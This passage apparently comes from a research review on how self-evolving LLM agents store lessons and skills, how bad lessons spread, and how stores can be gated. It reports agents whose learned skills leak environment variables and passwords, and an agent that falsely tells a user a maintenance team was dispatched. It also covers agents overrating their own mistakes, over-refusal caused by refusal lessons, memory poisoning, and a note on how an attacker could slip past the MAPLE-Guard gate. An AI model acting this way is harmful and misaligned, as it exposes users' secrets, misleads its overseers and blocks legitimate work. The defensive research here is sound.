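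The two results may be compatible, because these agents saw the full conversation rather than a few distilled lessons. Sun and colleagues tested which parts of the conversation mattered by blanking out the rest. Compared with 20 empty exchanges, restoring only the users' requests improved safety by 17 points on average, while restoring only the agent's responses improved it by 8. Distillation usually discards the requests and keeps advice about how to act, so it may remove the part that makes an agent careful. Neither group directly compared full conversations with distilled lessons.

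Sun and colleagues also replaced the agent's earlier responses with short agreeable ones, such as "Sure, I can help", and safety still improved. The form in which the agent sees its past work therefore seems to matter, since execution bias can't just be a tendency to comply again after complying before.

### The case against reviewing lessons one at a time

If harmless lessons can make an agent less safe, a gate that examines each new lesson separately may be looking in the wrong place. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

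1. Each lesson passes inspection on its own.
2. The harm comes from the joint effect of the lessons in a new context.
3. Therefore, inspecting lessons one at a time cannot find it.

Zhao and colleagues call the lessons benign because the original tasks were harmless, and they describe no safety review of the lessons themselves. The examples they print would probably pass a search for dangerous instructions. One lesson just tolerates unnecessary steps in a plan as long as the main steps work. A stricter reviewer might check whether each lesson includes a stopping condition. Almost none of the printed lessons do, so that reviewer would have to rewrite most of the store. The lessons behind the sensitive-execution cases are the best candidates for individual review, because some of them recommend actions that need an obvious exception.

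The new context clearly matters, since the same lessons came from harmless tasks and did damage only on harmful ones. The evidence for a joint effect is weaker. GPT-4o became less safe on Agent-SafetyBench as it retrieved more lessons at a time, and Qwen3-14B did worse in the household tests with seven or nine lessons than with one or three. But this would also happen if each lesson acted alone. If every lesson has an independent probability p of tipping the agent into a harmful action, then the probability that at least one of k lessons does so is

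1 − (1 − p)^k

which rises with k even though the lessons don't affect one another. To demonstrate a joint effect, the researchers would need to measure lessons separately and show that their individual effects don't explain the total.

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues came closer to isolating a joint effect in *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026). They studied coding assistants that keep their memory in text files. In each of 20 test tasks, the agent had a note describing a workflow that could expose login details. The researchers left the note unchanged and added up to 20,000 tokens of routine, unrelated developer conversations. In all seven combinations of model and platform, the agents exposed the details more often as memory grew. Conversations that were harmless on their own had changed how the agents used the note, though their length may have mattered more than their content. The example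 only partly supports the argument, because a reviewer could have caught the unsafe workflow in the note.

Even if lessons don't interact, testing them one at a time may be impractical. If GPT-4o's increase from 37% to 50% came equally from three lessons, each would have added a little over four points. Assuming independent runs, reliably telling a difference that small from chance would take roughly 2,000 harmful requests with the lesson and another 2,000 without it, but BrowserART has only 100.

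The conclusion is therefore too strong. A reviewer who knows about execution bias could add stopping conditions to individual lessons, and a large enough test could detect a lesson that does harm by itself. But a store can still be unsafe even if every lesson in it has passed inspection individually.

### Reviews that avoid the problem

An operator can test the whole store without knowing which lessons cause harm. If H(M) is the agent's harm rate on a fixed set of harmful requests with store M, and H(∅) is its rate with no lessons, the store's effect is

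Δ(M) = H(M) − H(∅)

A gate could reject an update to the store if Δ exceeds a set limit. Zhao and colleagues run similar safety tests repeatedly, but a rise in the harm rate does not trigger any change to the store. Shang and colleagues' Hot tier also tests skills together, but mainly for their effect on task success.

The test requests need to stay the same over time. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent on an Enron employee's mailbox from the period before the American energy company collapsed. Violations accumulated with and without memory, largely because the emails became more sensitive. The researchers therefore copied the memory every 200 interactions and tested each copy on the same 40 requests. They attributed a violation to memory only if the agent behaved safely without it and the unsafe content came from the retrieved material. Testing the whole store this way can show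 that it has become less safe, but not which lesson to remove, and it can detect only the kinds of harm that the requests cover.

Limiting how many lessons the agent retrieves is another safeguard that doesn't require identifying a bad lesson. In Al-Tawaha and colleagues' tests on simulated office work, memory designs that searched broadly through old material reached violation rates of about 30% to 50%, while a design that kept only recent material usually stayed between 10% and 20%. These rates depend on the chosen requests and don't estimate how often violations would occur in everyday use. A limit is only a partial solution, because three lessons at a time still raised the harm rate in all 21 of Zhao and colleagues' comparisons. Lower limits also leave out useful advice.

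A monitor can instead read the new request together with everything the agent has retrieved. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built one that caught 97% of memory-related violations in a simulated medical office and 98% in a university registrar's office. Judging by its published scores, only about half of its warnings in the medical office and about 40% in the registrar's office were correct, so it would often block or delay harmless work.

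Conditions of use can help even when a reviewer sees one lesson at a time, because the reviewer doesn't have to predict which lessons will appear together. For example, the reviewer could require the agent to decide whether a request is safe before applying any lesson about how to complete it. Shao and colleagues' instruction to treat memories as "for reference only" is a more general condition, and it recovered only part of the lost safety. Labels that record how far to trust a lesson's source would help less here, since all of these lessons came from the agent's own harmless work.

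### Adding lessons about refusing

A store could also include lessons about when not to act. Zhao and colleagues tested this with four models by mixing experience from 50 harmful tasks into the harmless experience. They kept these 50 tasks out of the later safety tests. One version of the store included only refusals of the harmful tasks, another only cases where the agent completed them, and a third both.

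Storing experience of completing harmful tasks raised the harm rate over time. Storing refusals kept it down, even when the store also included completed harmful tasks. But agents with refusals in memory also completed fewer harmless tasks. In the household tests, the store with both kinds of experience fell between the other two stores on safety and usefulness.

Zhao and colleagues plot these results as curves without printed values and infer over-refusal from the drop in completed tasks. Refusal lessons may also have taken some of the three places that useful lessons would otherwise have filled.

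Sun and colleagues placed examples of harmful requests and short refusals at the start of a conversation, then gave the agent ordinary, harmless tasks and counted how many it refused. The table shows the share that each model refused.

| Model | No examples | 5 examples | 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 9.2% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.6% | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 5.9% |
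| Qwen3-30B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0% | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 4 4B | 15.7% | 20.4% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.8% |

With 20 examples of full refusals placed in the conversation, the models behaved safely in 90% to 99% of cases on the researchers' own benchmark of 400 harmful requests. Average scores fell by 4.3 and 2.4 points on two benchmarks of ordinary tool use, but Llama-3.1-8B lost 20 points on one of them. The examples also made Qwen3-30B less safe on AgentHarm, a set of 176 harmful tasks, where its rate of safe behaviour dropped from 63% to 22%. Distilled refusal lessons might have a different effect, but an operator would need to test them before relying on them.

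One way to reduce over-refusal is to store each prohibition with similar requests that should be allowed. In *MEMBRANE*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a guard that does this. For example, an entry about requests for weapons blocks fictional or research scenarios that ask for operational details, but allows a request to brainstorm safety protocols. The guard wrongly blocked 7% to 14% of AgentHarm's 176 harmless tasks, compared with 28% to 53% for other guards that learn from stored cases.

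Choi and colleagues' guard decides whether a task reaches the agent, so their results don't show how the agent itself would use such entries. But the format would be easy to copy. A refusal lesson from the candle task could forbid putting a lit candle in a cabinet while allowing the agent to light one on a table.

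## How a bad lesson survives into later tasks

An unsafe lesson does no harm while it sits unused in the store. Mao and colleagues identify three conditions for it to carry harm from one task to another:

1. The learning method writes an unsafe procedure into a skill.
2. A later task retrieves the skill.
3. The agent follows it and causes harm that it wouldn't have caused without it.

A gate can stop a bad lesson at any of these points, but a single harm rate doesn't show which point needs attention. An agent that rarely writes unsafe skills but always reuses them could have the same harm rate as one that writes them constantly but seldom retrieves them.

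Ordinary mistakes spread in the same way. *Hippo* (2026), which presents a method for learning from past runs, describes a task on the code-hosting site GitLab that asked which of a user's repositories had more than 100 stars. The model that wrote the lesson could see that the answer was "N/A", and it advised returning N/A if no repository exceeded the threshold. The agent retrieved this lesson for three related tasks and answered N/A in all eight attempts at each, although the correct answers named repositories. The developers then hid the answer from the lesson writer and excluded lucky successes. The new lesson was to sort the projects by stars and check the counts, and the agent succeeded in every attempt at all three tasks.

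The first GitLab lesson is true as written, but it failed because it left out how to find the repositories. A reviewer could easily overlook that omission.

### Following a skill from task to task

Mao and colleagues built the test environment SkillMisevo-Gym to observe the three conditions separately. Every task starts in a new conversation and a fresh container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. When the task ends, the system erases everything except the skills, so any later change in behaviour should come from them. The system also saves a copy of the skills after each update and logs which ones the agent retrieves for each task. A language model scores every skill from 1 to 5 for unsafe content, and a score of 3 or more counts as unsafe.

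The tasks come from a companion benchmark, SkillMisevo-Bench, which has 25 episodes of 21 tasks. Each episode is built around one harmful goal. The agent receives three malicious tasks and then three related harmless ones, and goes through this cycle three times. The learning method updates the agent's skills after every group of three. The last three tasks are harmless and run in a new session, with no further learning. In total, the benchmark has 225 malicious tasks, 225 harmless tasks during learning and 75 harmless tasks at the end.

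An episode counts as misevolution if

Unsafe(L₇) and, for some final task q, Retrieved(q, L₇) and Harm(q, L₇) > Harm(q, L₀)

where L₇ is the final set of skills and L₀ is the set before any learning. Unsafe(L₇) means that the final set contains an unsafe skill, and Retrieved(q, L₇) means that task q retrieved one.

The researchers chose the task patterns because they could produce this failure. An automated attacker tried pairs of malicious and harmless tasks. It kept a pattern only if the malicious task succeeded, the harmless task was safe on its own, and the resulting skill was unsafe or made the harmless task harmful. Half of the learning tasks are malicious. The results therefore show what happens when agents meet such cases, but not how often such cases arise in ordinary use.

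The Git-hook example comes from one of these episodes, and the full record shows that harm spread before the final session. One of the harmless tasks in between was to write a Dockerfile, a file of instructions for building a container, with the "standard container self-registration convention". Without learned skills, the agent searched the project and wrote no file. When it had learned skills, it retrieved one for self-registration and completed the task, but its startup script sent all of the container's environment variables, which often include passwords, along with the registration.

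The final request was for the standard hooks, "including local dev-server restart and house config-sync". The agent without learned skills took "config-sync" to mean copying local templates, and its script sent nothing out. The agent with the skill took the same vague phrase to mean the procedure it had stored.

### Where the chain broke

Mao and colleagues tested four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw) with five learning methods each, plus Hermes with its built-in method, making 21 combinations. All ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, so the study compares the software around a model and can't show how other models would behave.

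All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills. In the new session, 19 retrieved them and 15 caused harm, or 14 according to a second judge. EvoSkill caused harm on every agent, in 25.3% to 30.7% of the final tasks. AutoSkill's harm rate varied more by agent, from 14.7% on OpenClaw to 29.3% on Codex. SkillOpt caused no harm in the new session on any of the four agents, even though it had written unsafe skills. An operator who checked only for harm in later tasks would have missed those skills, which an inspection of the store would have found.

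The count of 15 includes some weak cases. Each combination had only 75 final tasks, so a single harmful task gives a rate of 1.3%, and OpenClaw had one harmful task even without any learned skills.

When the researchers repeated the whole experiment with harmless tasks in place of the malicious ones, the average harm rate in the new session, across all combinations, fell from 13.1% (about 206 of 1,575 tasks) to 1.5% (23 tasks). The agents completed about as many of the final tasks as before (52.9%, compared with 50.1% in the original experiment). Most of the carried-over harm therefore came from the malicious tasks. But the agents sometimes stored unsafe skills even after harmless tasks. With Hermes's built-in method, the agent still retrieved an unsafe skill in 8 of the 75 final tasks and caused harm in 4.

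The middle condition is harder to verify than the other two. With EvoSkill on Codex, the log records an unsafe retrieval in 10 of the 75 final tasks, but at least 19 of the 75 ended in harm. Either some retrievals are missing from the log, or skills that the judge had rated safe contributed to the harm. The second possibility would be worse for a gate, because a reviewer using the same scale would have admitted those skills.

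The judges were fairly reliable. Three people labelled 450 runs without seeing the judges' verdicts or knowing which learning method was in use. Gemini 3 Flash, the main judge of harm, agreed with the majority label on 93.3% of the runs. The second judge, Grok 4.5, agreed on 93.6%, and pairs of humans agreed with each other on 93.8%. On a separate sample of about 100 skills, the model that scored unsafe content agreed with the human majority on 91%.

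That accuracy is good enough to trust a harm rate of 30%, but not one of 1%. The published error counts imply that Gemini wrongly flagged 12 of the 270 runs that the human majority considered harmless, or 4.4%. The sample deliberately included borderline cases, so the error rate on typical runs is probably lower. Still, the smallest carry-over rates could be entirely due to judging errors.

### How much exposure it takes

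Mao and colleagues tested how quickly the risk develops by stopping two of the combinations after zero, three, six or nine malicious tasks and running the new session with the skills that existed by then. The table shows the harm rate in that session.

| Malicious tasks so far | Claude Code with AutoSkill | Hermes with built-in method | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 25.3% | 16.0% |
| 3 | 30.7% | 40.0% | 35.3% |
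| 6 | 30.7% | 37.3% | 34.0% |
| 9 | 34.7% | 48.0% | 41.3% |

About three quarters of the total increase had occurred by the end of the third malicious task. If this pattern holds more widely, a gate that waits for a problem to recur will usually act too late.

However, the average harm rate before any malicious task is puzzlingly high at 16.0%, compared with 1.5% in the experiment with only harmless tasks. The last row doesn't match the main results either, where Claude Code with AutoSkill had a harm rate of 16.0% after the same nine malicious tasks. The rise within the table may well be real, but the table's percentages shouldn't be compared with those from the other experiments.

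Task order mainly affected harm during learning. When all the malicious tasks came first, the two combinations caused harm in 40.7% of the harmless learning tasks, compared with 19.8% when the malicious tasks came last. The researchers attribute the difference to early unsafe skills having more later tasks to affect. This makes sense, but it doesn't explain the 19.8%, because if the malicious tasks really came last, the agents hadn't yet learned anything from them. That harm may be the same unexplained background harm that appears in the first row of the table.

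In the new session, the order of the tasks made little difference. The average harm rate was 44.7% when the malicious tasks came first and 42.7% when they came last. Nine harmless tasks and the updates that followed them didn't clean up the store. Mixing harmless and malicious tasks within each update changed the harm rates by less than 2.5 points. An operator therefore can't count on ordinary work to reduce the effect of a bad skill.

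Repeated use can also make an agent rely more heavily on what it has learned. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested six models on tasks where conditions had changed since an earlier method worked. The agents succeeded in 46% of cases with one earlier task in the conversation, 33% with three, and 26% with ten. When the experience was still valid, success stayed between 97% and 100%. Out-of-date experience also hurt performance when the agents stored it as notes or skills instead. The lessons had been correct when the agents wrote them, so a write-time reviewer would have had no reason to reject them.

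### How a flaw passes into new lessons

A flaw can outlive the lesson it came from. The model has the existing store in its prompt when it writes new lessons, so it can copy the flaw into them. Deleting the original lesson does not remove the later ones that inherited its flaw.

In one of Shang and colleagues' examples, the agent wrote a faulty skill in round 3 for resolving Git conflicts. In round 4 it drew on that skill to write two more, for merging and rebasing (two ways of combining changes). After the researchers deleted the original, the other two remained, and the agent kept failing 4 of 7 Git-related test tasks. The case illustrates the idea well but doesn't prove that the two derived skills caused the failures. Proving that would require knowing how many of the seven tasks the agent failed without them.

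A flaw can also reach new lessons through the agent's behaviour. A bad lesson leads to a bad run, and the model then writes a lesson about that run. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) uses "propagation" for an error's effect on behaviour and "reproduction" for its reappearance in a new lesson. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) had already reported a simple version of this cycle in stores of raw trajectories. It compared a driving agent that stored its own imperfect routes with one that stored the correct routes. The agent that stored its own routes did worse from early on, because each flawed route could serve as an example for the next.

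*When Errors Become Memories* (2026) tried to measure how much each path contributes. The researchers put an error into the long-term memory of a conversational model and tracked it over later turns. Errors about a user's preferences lasted mainly because the memory system kept copying them forward. Errors about plans also changed which questions came next, and the answers to those questions helped the error persist. The relative contribution of the two paths differed between the two small models tested. A reviewer who checks only whether a new lesson copies an old one would miss errors that persist through later questions and answers.

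Tracing which later skills inherit from a bad one is difficult even in principle. Shang and colleagues define a skill's descendants as those written while it was in the model's context. But in an ungated system every existing skill is in context, so this definition counts everything written after a bad skill as its descendant, even though the bad skill probably had no influence on most of them. A useful record of lineage has to show which earlier lessons shaped a new one, and a lesson's presence in the prompt is only weak evidence that it did.

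### The rise and fall of an ungated store

If bad lessons lead to more bad lessons, an agent that stores everything should eventually get worse. Shang and colleagues report this decline in an agent that spent five rounds learning from 50 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of difficult command-line work. The agent kept every skill it wrote, and its prompt included all of them.

| Round | Skills in store | Tasks solved |
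|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 3 (written by hand) | 46% |
| 1 | 35 | 48% |
| 2 | 68 | 60% |
| 3 | 105 | 62% |
| 4 | 141 | 52% |
| 5 | 179 | 50% |

Shang and colleagues call the peak a tipping point, after which new skills do more harm than good. Their evidence is fairly weak. Each task is worth two points, so the whole decline amounts to about six tasks, and the 95% confidence intervals are about 30 points wide and overlap. The researchers acknowledge this but argue that chance couldn't produce the overall shape, since the agent with their gate improved in every round.

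That argument is too strong. If the scores for rounds 3 and 5 were independent samples of 50 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 10 points, so a 12-point drop wouldn't be remarkable. The agent attempted each task three times, and the tasks were the same in every round, so the comparison is probably somewhat more precise than this. But picking the best of several noisy rounds as the starting point makes any later decline look larger. It is also unclear which round scored highest, because the published results by difficulty add up to 62% for round 2 and 60% for round 3, the reverse of the printed totals.

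The decline could also be real but have little to do with bad skills, because even good advice is harder to use in a long list than in a short one. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of skill libraries, cites an experiment in which a model selected the right skill 96% to 98% of the time from a library of 16 to 32 skills, but only 78% of the time from 128 and 64% from 256. *Skill-Use* (2026) tested smaller libraries and found that performance dropped between one and ten skills, then barely changed up to 30. Shang and colleagues' store already held 35 skills after the first round, so the two findings are compatible. If crowding is the main problem, the remedy is a smaller store or better retrieval, and a gate would help partly by limiting the number of skills.

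The final store was still useful for simpler tasks. On 200 tasks that each required a single command, the agent with all 179 skills succeeded 65.5% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the agent with three hand-written skills.

Later rounds can bring stagnation rather than decline. *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (2026) examined 42 runs in which a system kept a revised skill only if it scored better on a set of validation tasks. Of the 55 versions that set a new best score, 38 appeared in the first four rounds. After that, most of the effort went into candidates that the system rejected, so scores usually stopped improving. However, one skill that the system accepted lowered the final test score by 6.6 points.

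### Is the damage irreversible?

Shang and colleagues then tried to repair the ungated store. They identified eight harmful source skills and compared two repairs. One deleted only those eight, and the other also deleted their descendants, using lineage information that a real system usually wouldn't have.

Task success had fallen by 12.3 points, from 62.3% to 50.0%. Deleting the eight source skills recovered 1.7 points, and deleting their descendants recovered another 5.0. The remaining 5.6 points were not recovered. The researchers conclude that contamination is "structurally irreversible" and that a check before storage is therefore necessary.

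The formal argument behind this claim supports something weaker. If M_r is the store after round r, s a bad skill, desc(s) its descendants and R the agent's success rate with a given store, the claim is that

R(M_r \ {s}) < R(M_r \ ({s} ∪ desc(s)))

The inequality means that deleting a bad skill and its descendants works better than deleting the bad skill alone. Shang and colleagues say that this holds whenever at least one descendant has inherited the flaw. But it may not hold even then, because a flawed descendant can still help more than it hurts. If the inequality does hold, it shows that repair requires deleting more skills, not that repair is impossible.

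The 5.6 points can't be the work of the descendants, since the second method had already deleted them. There are at least three other explanations:

- **Noise.** The remaining gap is less than three tasks out of 50, and the 1.7 points recovered by deleting the sources is less than one. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026), a reanalysis of another skill benchmark, found that apparent losses from skills were no more common than chance would produce with up to three trials per condition. After correction for multiple testing, no task showed a significant loss.
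- **Undetected bad skills.** The store held 179 skills, and the researchers may have missed some harmful ones that didn't descend from the eight.
- **Lost good skills.** Some of the deleted descendants probably contained useful advice, and deleting them would have cost the agent some successes.

Stored skills can also get worse by losing useful content. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six models rewrite expert-written skills 30 times without any information about how well the skills worked. Success on a benchmark of 87 tasks fell by 14.6 points on average, a little more than the drop in Shang and colleagues' experiment. The models had mostly discarded knowledge they wouldn't have come up with themselves. The researchers could restore this knowledge only because they still had the original skills. When they did, the agents regained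 most of the lost success.

The same approach would work on the ungated store. In Shang and colleagues' formula, the store only grows and the model's weights never change. Deleting the 74 skills added in rounds 4 and 5 would therefore leave the agent with exactly the store it had after round 3, and its expected success rate would return to what it was then. The researchers didn't test this, but this reasoning contradicts their statement that no later operation can restore the earlier state.

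An operator who restores an earlier copy of the store loses every good lesson learned since, and has to know which copy was sound. In systems that rewrite lessons in place, the operator must also have saved earlier versions. Changing the store cannot undo what the agent has already done, such as sending out a file of passwords.

A more selective repair needs records of which items were derived from which sources. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, tested six existing memory systems after a source had been deleted or corrected, or after a tool had changed. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items were still available to the agent. The researchers' own method follows the recorded links from the source and withdraws everything derived from it before attempting any repairs. It left no affected items available, but that result is guaranteed by design and depends on complete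 records. Depending on the test, the method could repair and restore only 5% to 45% of the derived items it considered repairable. The practical obstacle is mostly missing records, which a system can start keeping from its first lesson, but even with good records, most of what was derived from a bad source can't be restored.

The rollback experiment measures competence rather than harm, so a search for skills that lower success could leave the Git-hook skill in the store. Mao and colleagues' results don't show whether harm is inherited in the same way. In their tests, harm persisted through several rounds of harmless updates, but they didn't delete the original unsafe skills and measure how much harm the skills derived from them still caused.

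## Reviewing a lesson by reading it

The best time to stop a bad lesson is before it enters the store, because deleting it rarely undoes all the damage once other lessons have drawn on it. Before then, a reviewer can read the lesson, the trajectory behind it and the record of where its information came from. Reading is quick and doesn't require running the agent again. Its main weakness is that the reviewer is often the same model that wrote the lesson.

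### Fixed rules

The simplest checks are ordinary code. A format rule can reject a lesson that has no conditions of use or no link to the trajectory it came from. A list of prohibited operations can reject one that contains a password or a command to erase a disk. These rules take almost no compute and always give the same result for the same lesson, but they only match wording.

A slightly stronger rule compares what a skill needs with what the agent is allowed to do. Badhe and colleagues treat a skill as a package that declares the tools it uses, and they require that

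T_s ⊆ T_permitted(x_t)

where T_s is the skill's set of tools and T_permitted(x_t) is the set the agent may use in its current state x_t. This would stop a skill for reading logs from calling a payment service. It wouldn't stop the Git-hook skill, which only needs to write a file in the project, and the agent must be able to do that to install any hook at all.

### SafeCoEvo's rules for memory

Rules about a lesson's meaning need a reader that understands the lesson, which in most systems is a language model. *SafeCoEvo* has an unusually detailed written policy. After each task, a model called the Evolution Agent receives the full trajectory and the benchmark's verdict on whether the agent behaved safely and finished the job. It may then write a lesson under these rules:

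- The benchmark's verdict must confirm that something went wrong. If there is no verdict, there is no lesson.
- The lesson must apply to other tasks. It must not contain credentials, private data, the text of an attack, exact tool names or the answer to the task.
- The model must name the most specific cause that the evidence supports. A safety block proves neither that the action was dangerous nor that the safety guard was too strict.
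- The lesson may suggest another method after an ordinary failure, but never a way around a safety block.
- Warnings and limits from a trusted tool count as evidence, but text that a stranger could have placed in the tool's output does not have the same authority.
- If the evidence supports both getting more done and being more careful, the lesson should state the condition that separates the two cases.

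Suppose a guard stops an agent from emailing a sales report to an outside address. The model may write that the agent should confirm the recipient with the user, finish the parts of the task that don't involve sending anything, or say that it couldn't send the report. It may not write "use the file-sharing tool instead". If the verdict later shows that the recipient was authorized, the model may record what made the email acceptable.

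Each lesson also needs an identifier, tags, a flag for whether the evidence is verified, and a fingerprint of its source trajectory so that a later reviewer can find it. The model must also list harmless tasks that the change might obstruct.

The developers print one full example. A user reports power cuts in the "northern sector" of a city. The agent finds three grids labelled Sector 1, 2 and 3, notes that none is clearly the northern one, and sends a maintenance team to Sector 1 anyway. A final status check shows no team dispatched, but the agent tells the user that one is on its way. The Evolution Agent writes two lessons from this. The first is not to change critical infrastructure while the target is unclear, and to ask the user or offer a plan instead. The second is not to "fabricate" a claim that the status check contradicts.

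Both lessons look sensible, but the trajectory is less clear than the second one implies. The dispatch tool had returned a success message, so the agent had conflicting evidence and reported only the more convenient half. A more accurate lesson would be to report the conflict. Someone who read only the lesson would never notice that the evidence conflicted.

The policy's main weakness is enforcement. The rules are in the prompt of the model that writes the lessons, and the automatic check afterward covers only the update's structure. If the model misreads a safety block as an ordinary failure, nothing else in the write step would catch the mistake. *RSIAgent* (2026), a system for agents that explore new environments, similarly puts its rules in a prompt. They permit claims about causes only where the evidence supports them, and forbid recording a failed run as a verified success. The agent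 then reviews its whole memory before the update takes effect, but in the same conversation where it wrote the new lessons.

The experiments changed memory, skills, prompts and permissions together, so the results don't show how well the memory rules work on their own. These updates reduced the rate of unsafe outcomes from 20% to 0% on 200 held-out tasks involving attacks on the agent. But the rate rose from 17% to 23% on 100 held-out tasks involving other safety risks, so carefully written rules for lessons don't guarantee a safer agent. The rate on those tasks returned to 17% only when the developers also retrained the guard on the full stream of tasks.

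### Scoring a lesson by its source

A reviewer can also ask who supplied the information. Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MAPLE-Guard*, present a gate that gives most weight to origin. It protects groups of agents that share memory from an attacker who controls one or a few of them. The gate uses text patterns and stored metadata, with no language model. It rates each item from 0 to 1 on eight signals and combines them into a risk score:

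r = 0.24p + 0.20l + 0.14s + 0.14i + 0.12b + 0.10t + 0.04d + 0.02a

The provenance signal p is high for outside or unverified sources. The lineage signal l rises with each sign that the item has passed between agents, and s rises if the text includes a claim that someone has validated it. Signal i detects instructions to reuse or prioritize the item, b detects text that ties a question to a particular answer, and t detects trigger phrases. Signal d measures how often retrieved items repeat the same answer, and a is higher when the system has less trust in the agent that wrote the item.

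The gate then applies the first matching row of this table. It also uses h, a stored estimate of how hazardous the content is, and τ, the system's trust in the source.

| Decision | Condition |
|---|---|
| Reject | The text matches a pattern for passwords or other secrets. |
| Quarantine | r ≥ 0.50 and (p ≥ 0.45 or l ≥ 0.36); or p ≥ 0.45 and (b ≥ 0.25 or s ≥ 0.25); or h ≥ 0.65 and τ ≤ 0.35 |
| Rewrite | The text matches an instruction pattern, or r ≥ 0.38 and (b > 0 or s > 0). |
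| Allow | None of the above applies. |

When the gate "rewrites" an item, it adds a notice that the evidence is unverified and lowers the item's scores, but leaves the original instruction in place.

Suppose the purchasing agent picked up the planted lesson about a supplier's invoices from the supplier's website. The external source adds 0.45 to p and the "external" verification label adds 0.40, for a total of 0.85. If the text matches none of the patterns and trust in the writing agent is at its default, r is only about 0.21. The gate would allow the lesson unless the system already had a high hazard estimate and low trust for it. If the text also includes the phrase "has been verified", s becomes 0.32 and the gate quarantines the lesson. An attacker who knew the rule would leave that phrase out. Provenance and lineage together add at most 0.44 to r, so a lesson's origin alone can never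 bring r to 0.50.

In a test based on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, the full system defended successfully in 88.4% of cases, compared with 65.0% for a version that filtered memory only at retrieval. Both figures are averages over four ways of connecting the agents, using one model. The system updated its trust scores using the benchmark's correct answers, which a deployed agent wouldn't have, and the attackers generally didn't know about the gate.

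Quarantine by source can be simpler than this. In *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory*, Zang, Cao and colleagues (2026) present MemGauge, a framework that varies one part of a memory system at a time. One of its policies blocks retrieval of every record from a source marked as untrusted. Another quarantines new records whose numbers conflict with trusted ones, and a third keeps only records that agree with confirmed outcomes. They tested 11 models on 200 questions, with and without an attacker's information in memory. Changing the policy could shift the attack's success rate substantially while hardly affecting accuracy when there was no attack, but the direction and size of the shift depended on the policy.

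Storing less information had a clearer drawback. When the system admitted less than 30% of each interaction, attacks almost never succeeded, but accuracy was only about 15% to 20%. When it admitted everything, attacks succeeded in 37% to 64% of cases. A policy that separates records by source might avoid this trade-off, but it depends on correct labels. It also doesn't block bad lessons, such as the Git-hook skill, that come from trusted sources.

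### A model as critic

A language model can compare a proposed memory with the text it came from. Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, do this for facts extracted from conversations. The model rates how well the source supports the fact, from 0 for contradicted to 1 for fully supported. It repeats the rating K times, and the gate admits the fact if the average is high enough:

(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K ≥ τ

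where s_k is the k-th rating. The recommended settings are K = 5 and τ = 0.7, with τ now standing for a threshold and not for trust.

To test the gate, Zhang and Li took facts from real long conversations and made a false copy of each by changing one detail, such as the country someone had moved from. In one set of 50 pairs, the gate admitted 29 true facts and 15 false ones, as calculated from the published rates. In another set of 41 pairs, it admitted 38 true facts and 22 false ones. On a synthetic test, only 1.2% of the facts it admitted were false, but the researchers treat that result as an upper bound on the gate's performance because the contexts were simple and a model from the same family had written the errors.

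The method would need a different question to work as a safety gate, because a lesson that accurately records a bad idea would score close to 1. For example, the trajectory fully supports the Git-hook skill, since the user did ask for it.

### When the reviewer shares the author's mistakes

Asking the same model five times mostly removes random variation. If the errors of any two ratings have a correlation of ρ, then K ratings are worth as much as

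K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With K = 5 and ρ = 0.8, five ratings are worth about 1.2. Zhang and Li's gate uses one model both to extract facts and to check them, so a detail that the model misread while writing may look right to it again while checking.

Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, study this problem in agents that grade their own past work. Let U be the true usefulness of a memory, r the grade the agent gave it and V the grade from a separate verifier. The agent's error is b = r − U and the verifier's error is ν = V − U. Among the wrong memories in their tests, b was positive on average, which means that the agents overrated their own mistakes. A useful verifier must satisfy two conditions:

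- Corr(V, U) is high, so its grades follow the truth.
- |Corr(ν, b)| is low, so its errors don't fall on the same memories as the agent's.

The researchers call the requirement the Error-Independence Assumption. A more capable model can satisfy the first condition and still fail the second. Suppose an agent writes a database query that uses the order date where the question asks for the delivery date, and rates it 0.9. A stronger model might grade most queries more accurately but make the same mistake here and approve the memory that needs correcting. In these experiments, stronger models, models from other families and panels of judges were all not independent enough. The researchers suggest using evidence that fails in different ways, such as retrieved documents or the result of running a program, but they don't claim that model judges can never work.

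Lowering every grade by the same amount doesn't help either, because it leaves the order of the memories unchanged. The order matters when a system prefers highly graded memories. For example, a store might hold 90 correct memories graded 1 and 10 wrong ones, and the system might retrieve each memory with probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is its grade. The wrong memories would make up 3.9% of retrievals if they were accurately graded 0, but 9.1% if the agent had graded them 0.9. Even when retrieval ignores the grades, an agent that can see them may trust a wrong memory more because of its grade.

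LUCID, the proposed remedy, uses a separate signal to find overrated memories and lowers their grades without access to correct answers. On BIRD, a benchmark in which an agent turns questions into database queries, the agent with LUCID was right 56.9% of the time, compared with 54.0% for an agent that trusted its own grades and 52.4% for one with no memory. Correcting the grades therefore roughly tripled the gain from memory, from 1.6 to 4.5 percentage points. The benchmark measures accuracy, so the result doesn't show whether the same signal would find lessons that are correct but dangerous.

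### Reviewers built on different models

In *Beyond Self-Reflection*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) use several models to try to make errors independent. Two models each attempt a task twice. A third compares the four trajectories and proposes lessons, stating when each one applies. The first two models then vote separately on each lesson, with access to the trajectories and task rules, and the system stores a lesson only if both approve.

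The researchers want to stop what they call the Self-Confirmation Trap, in which an agent makes a mistake and then stores a lesson that justifies it. In their example, an airline forbids customers from using travel certificates to pay for changes to a reservation. The agent tries to pay that way, and the system rejects the payment. The agent concludes it did the steps in the wrong order and stores advice to reorder them and try again.

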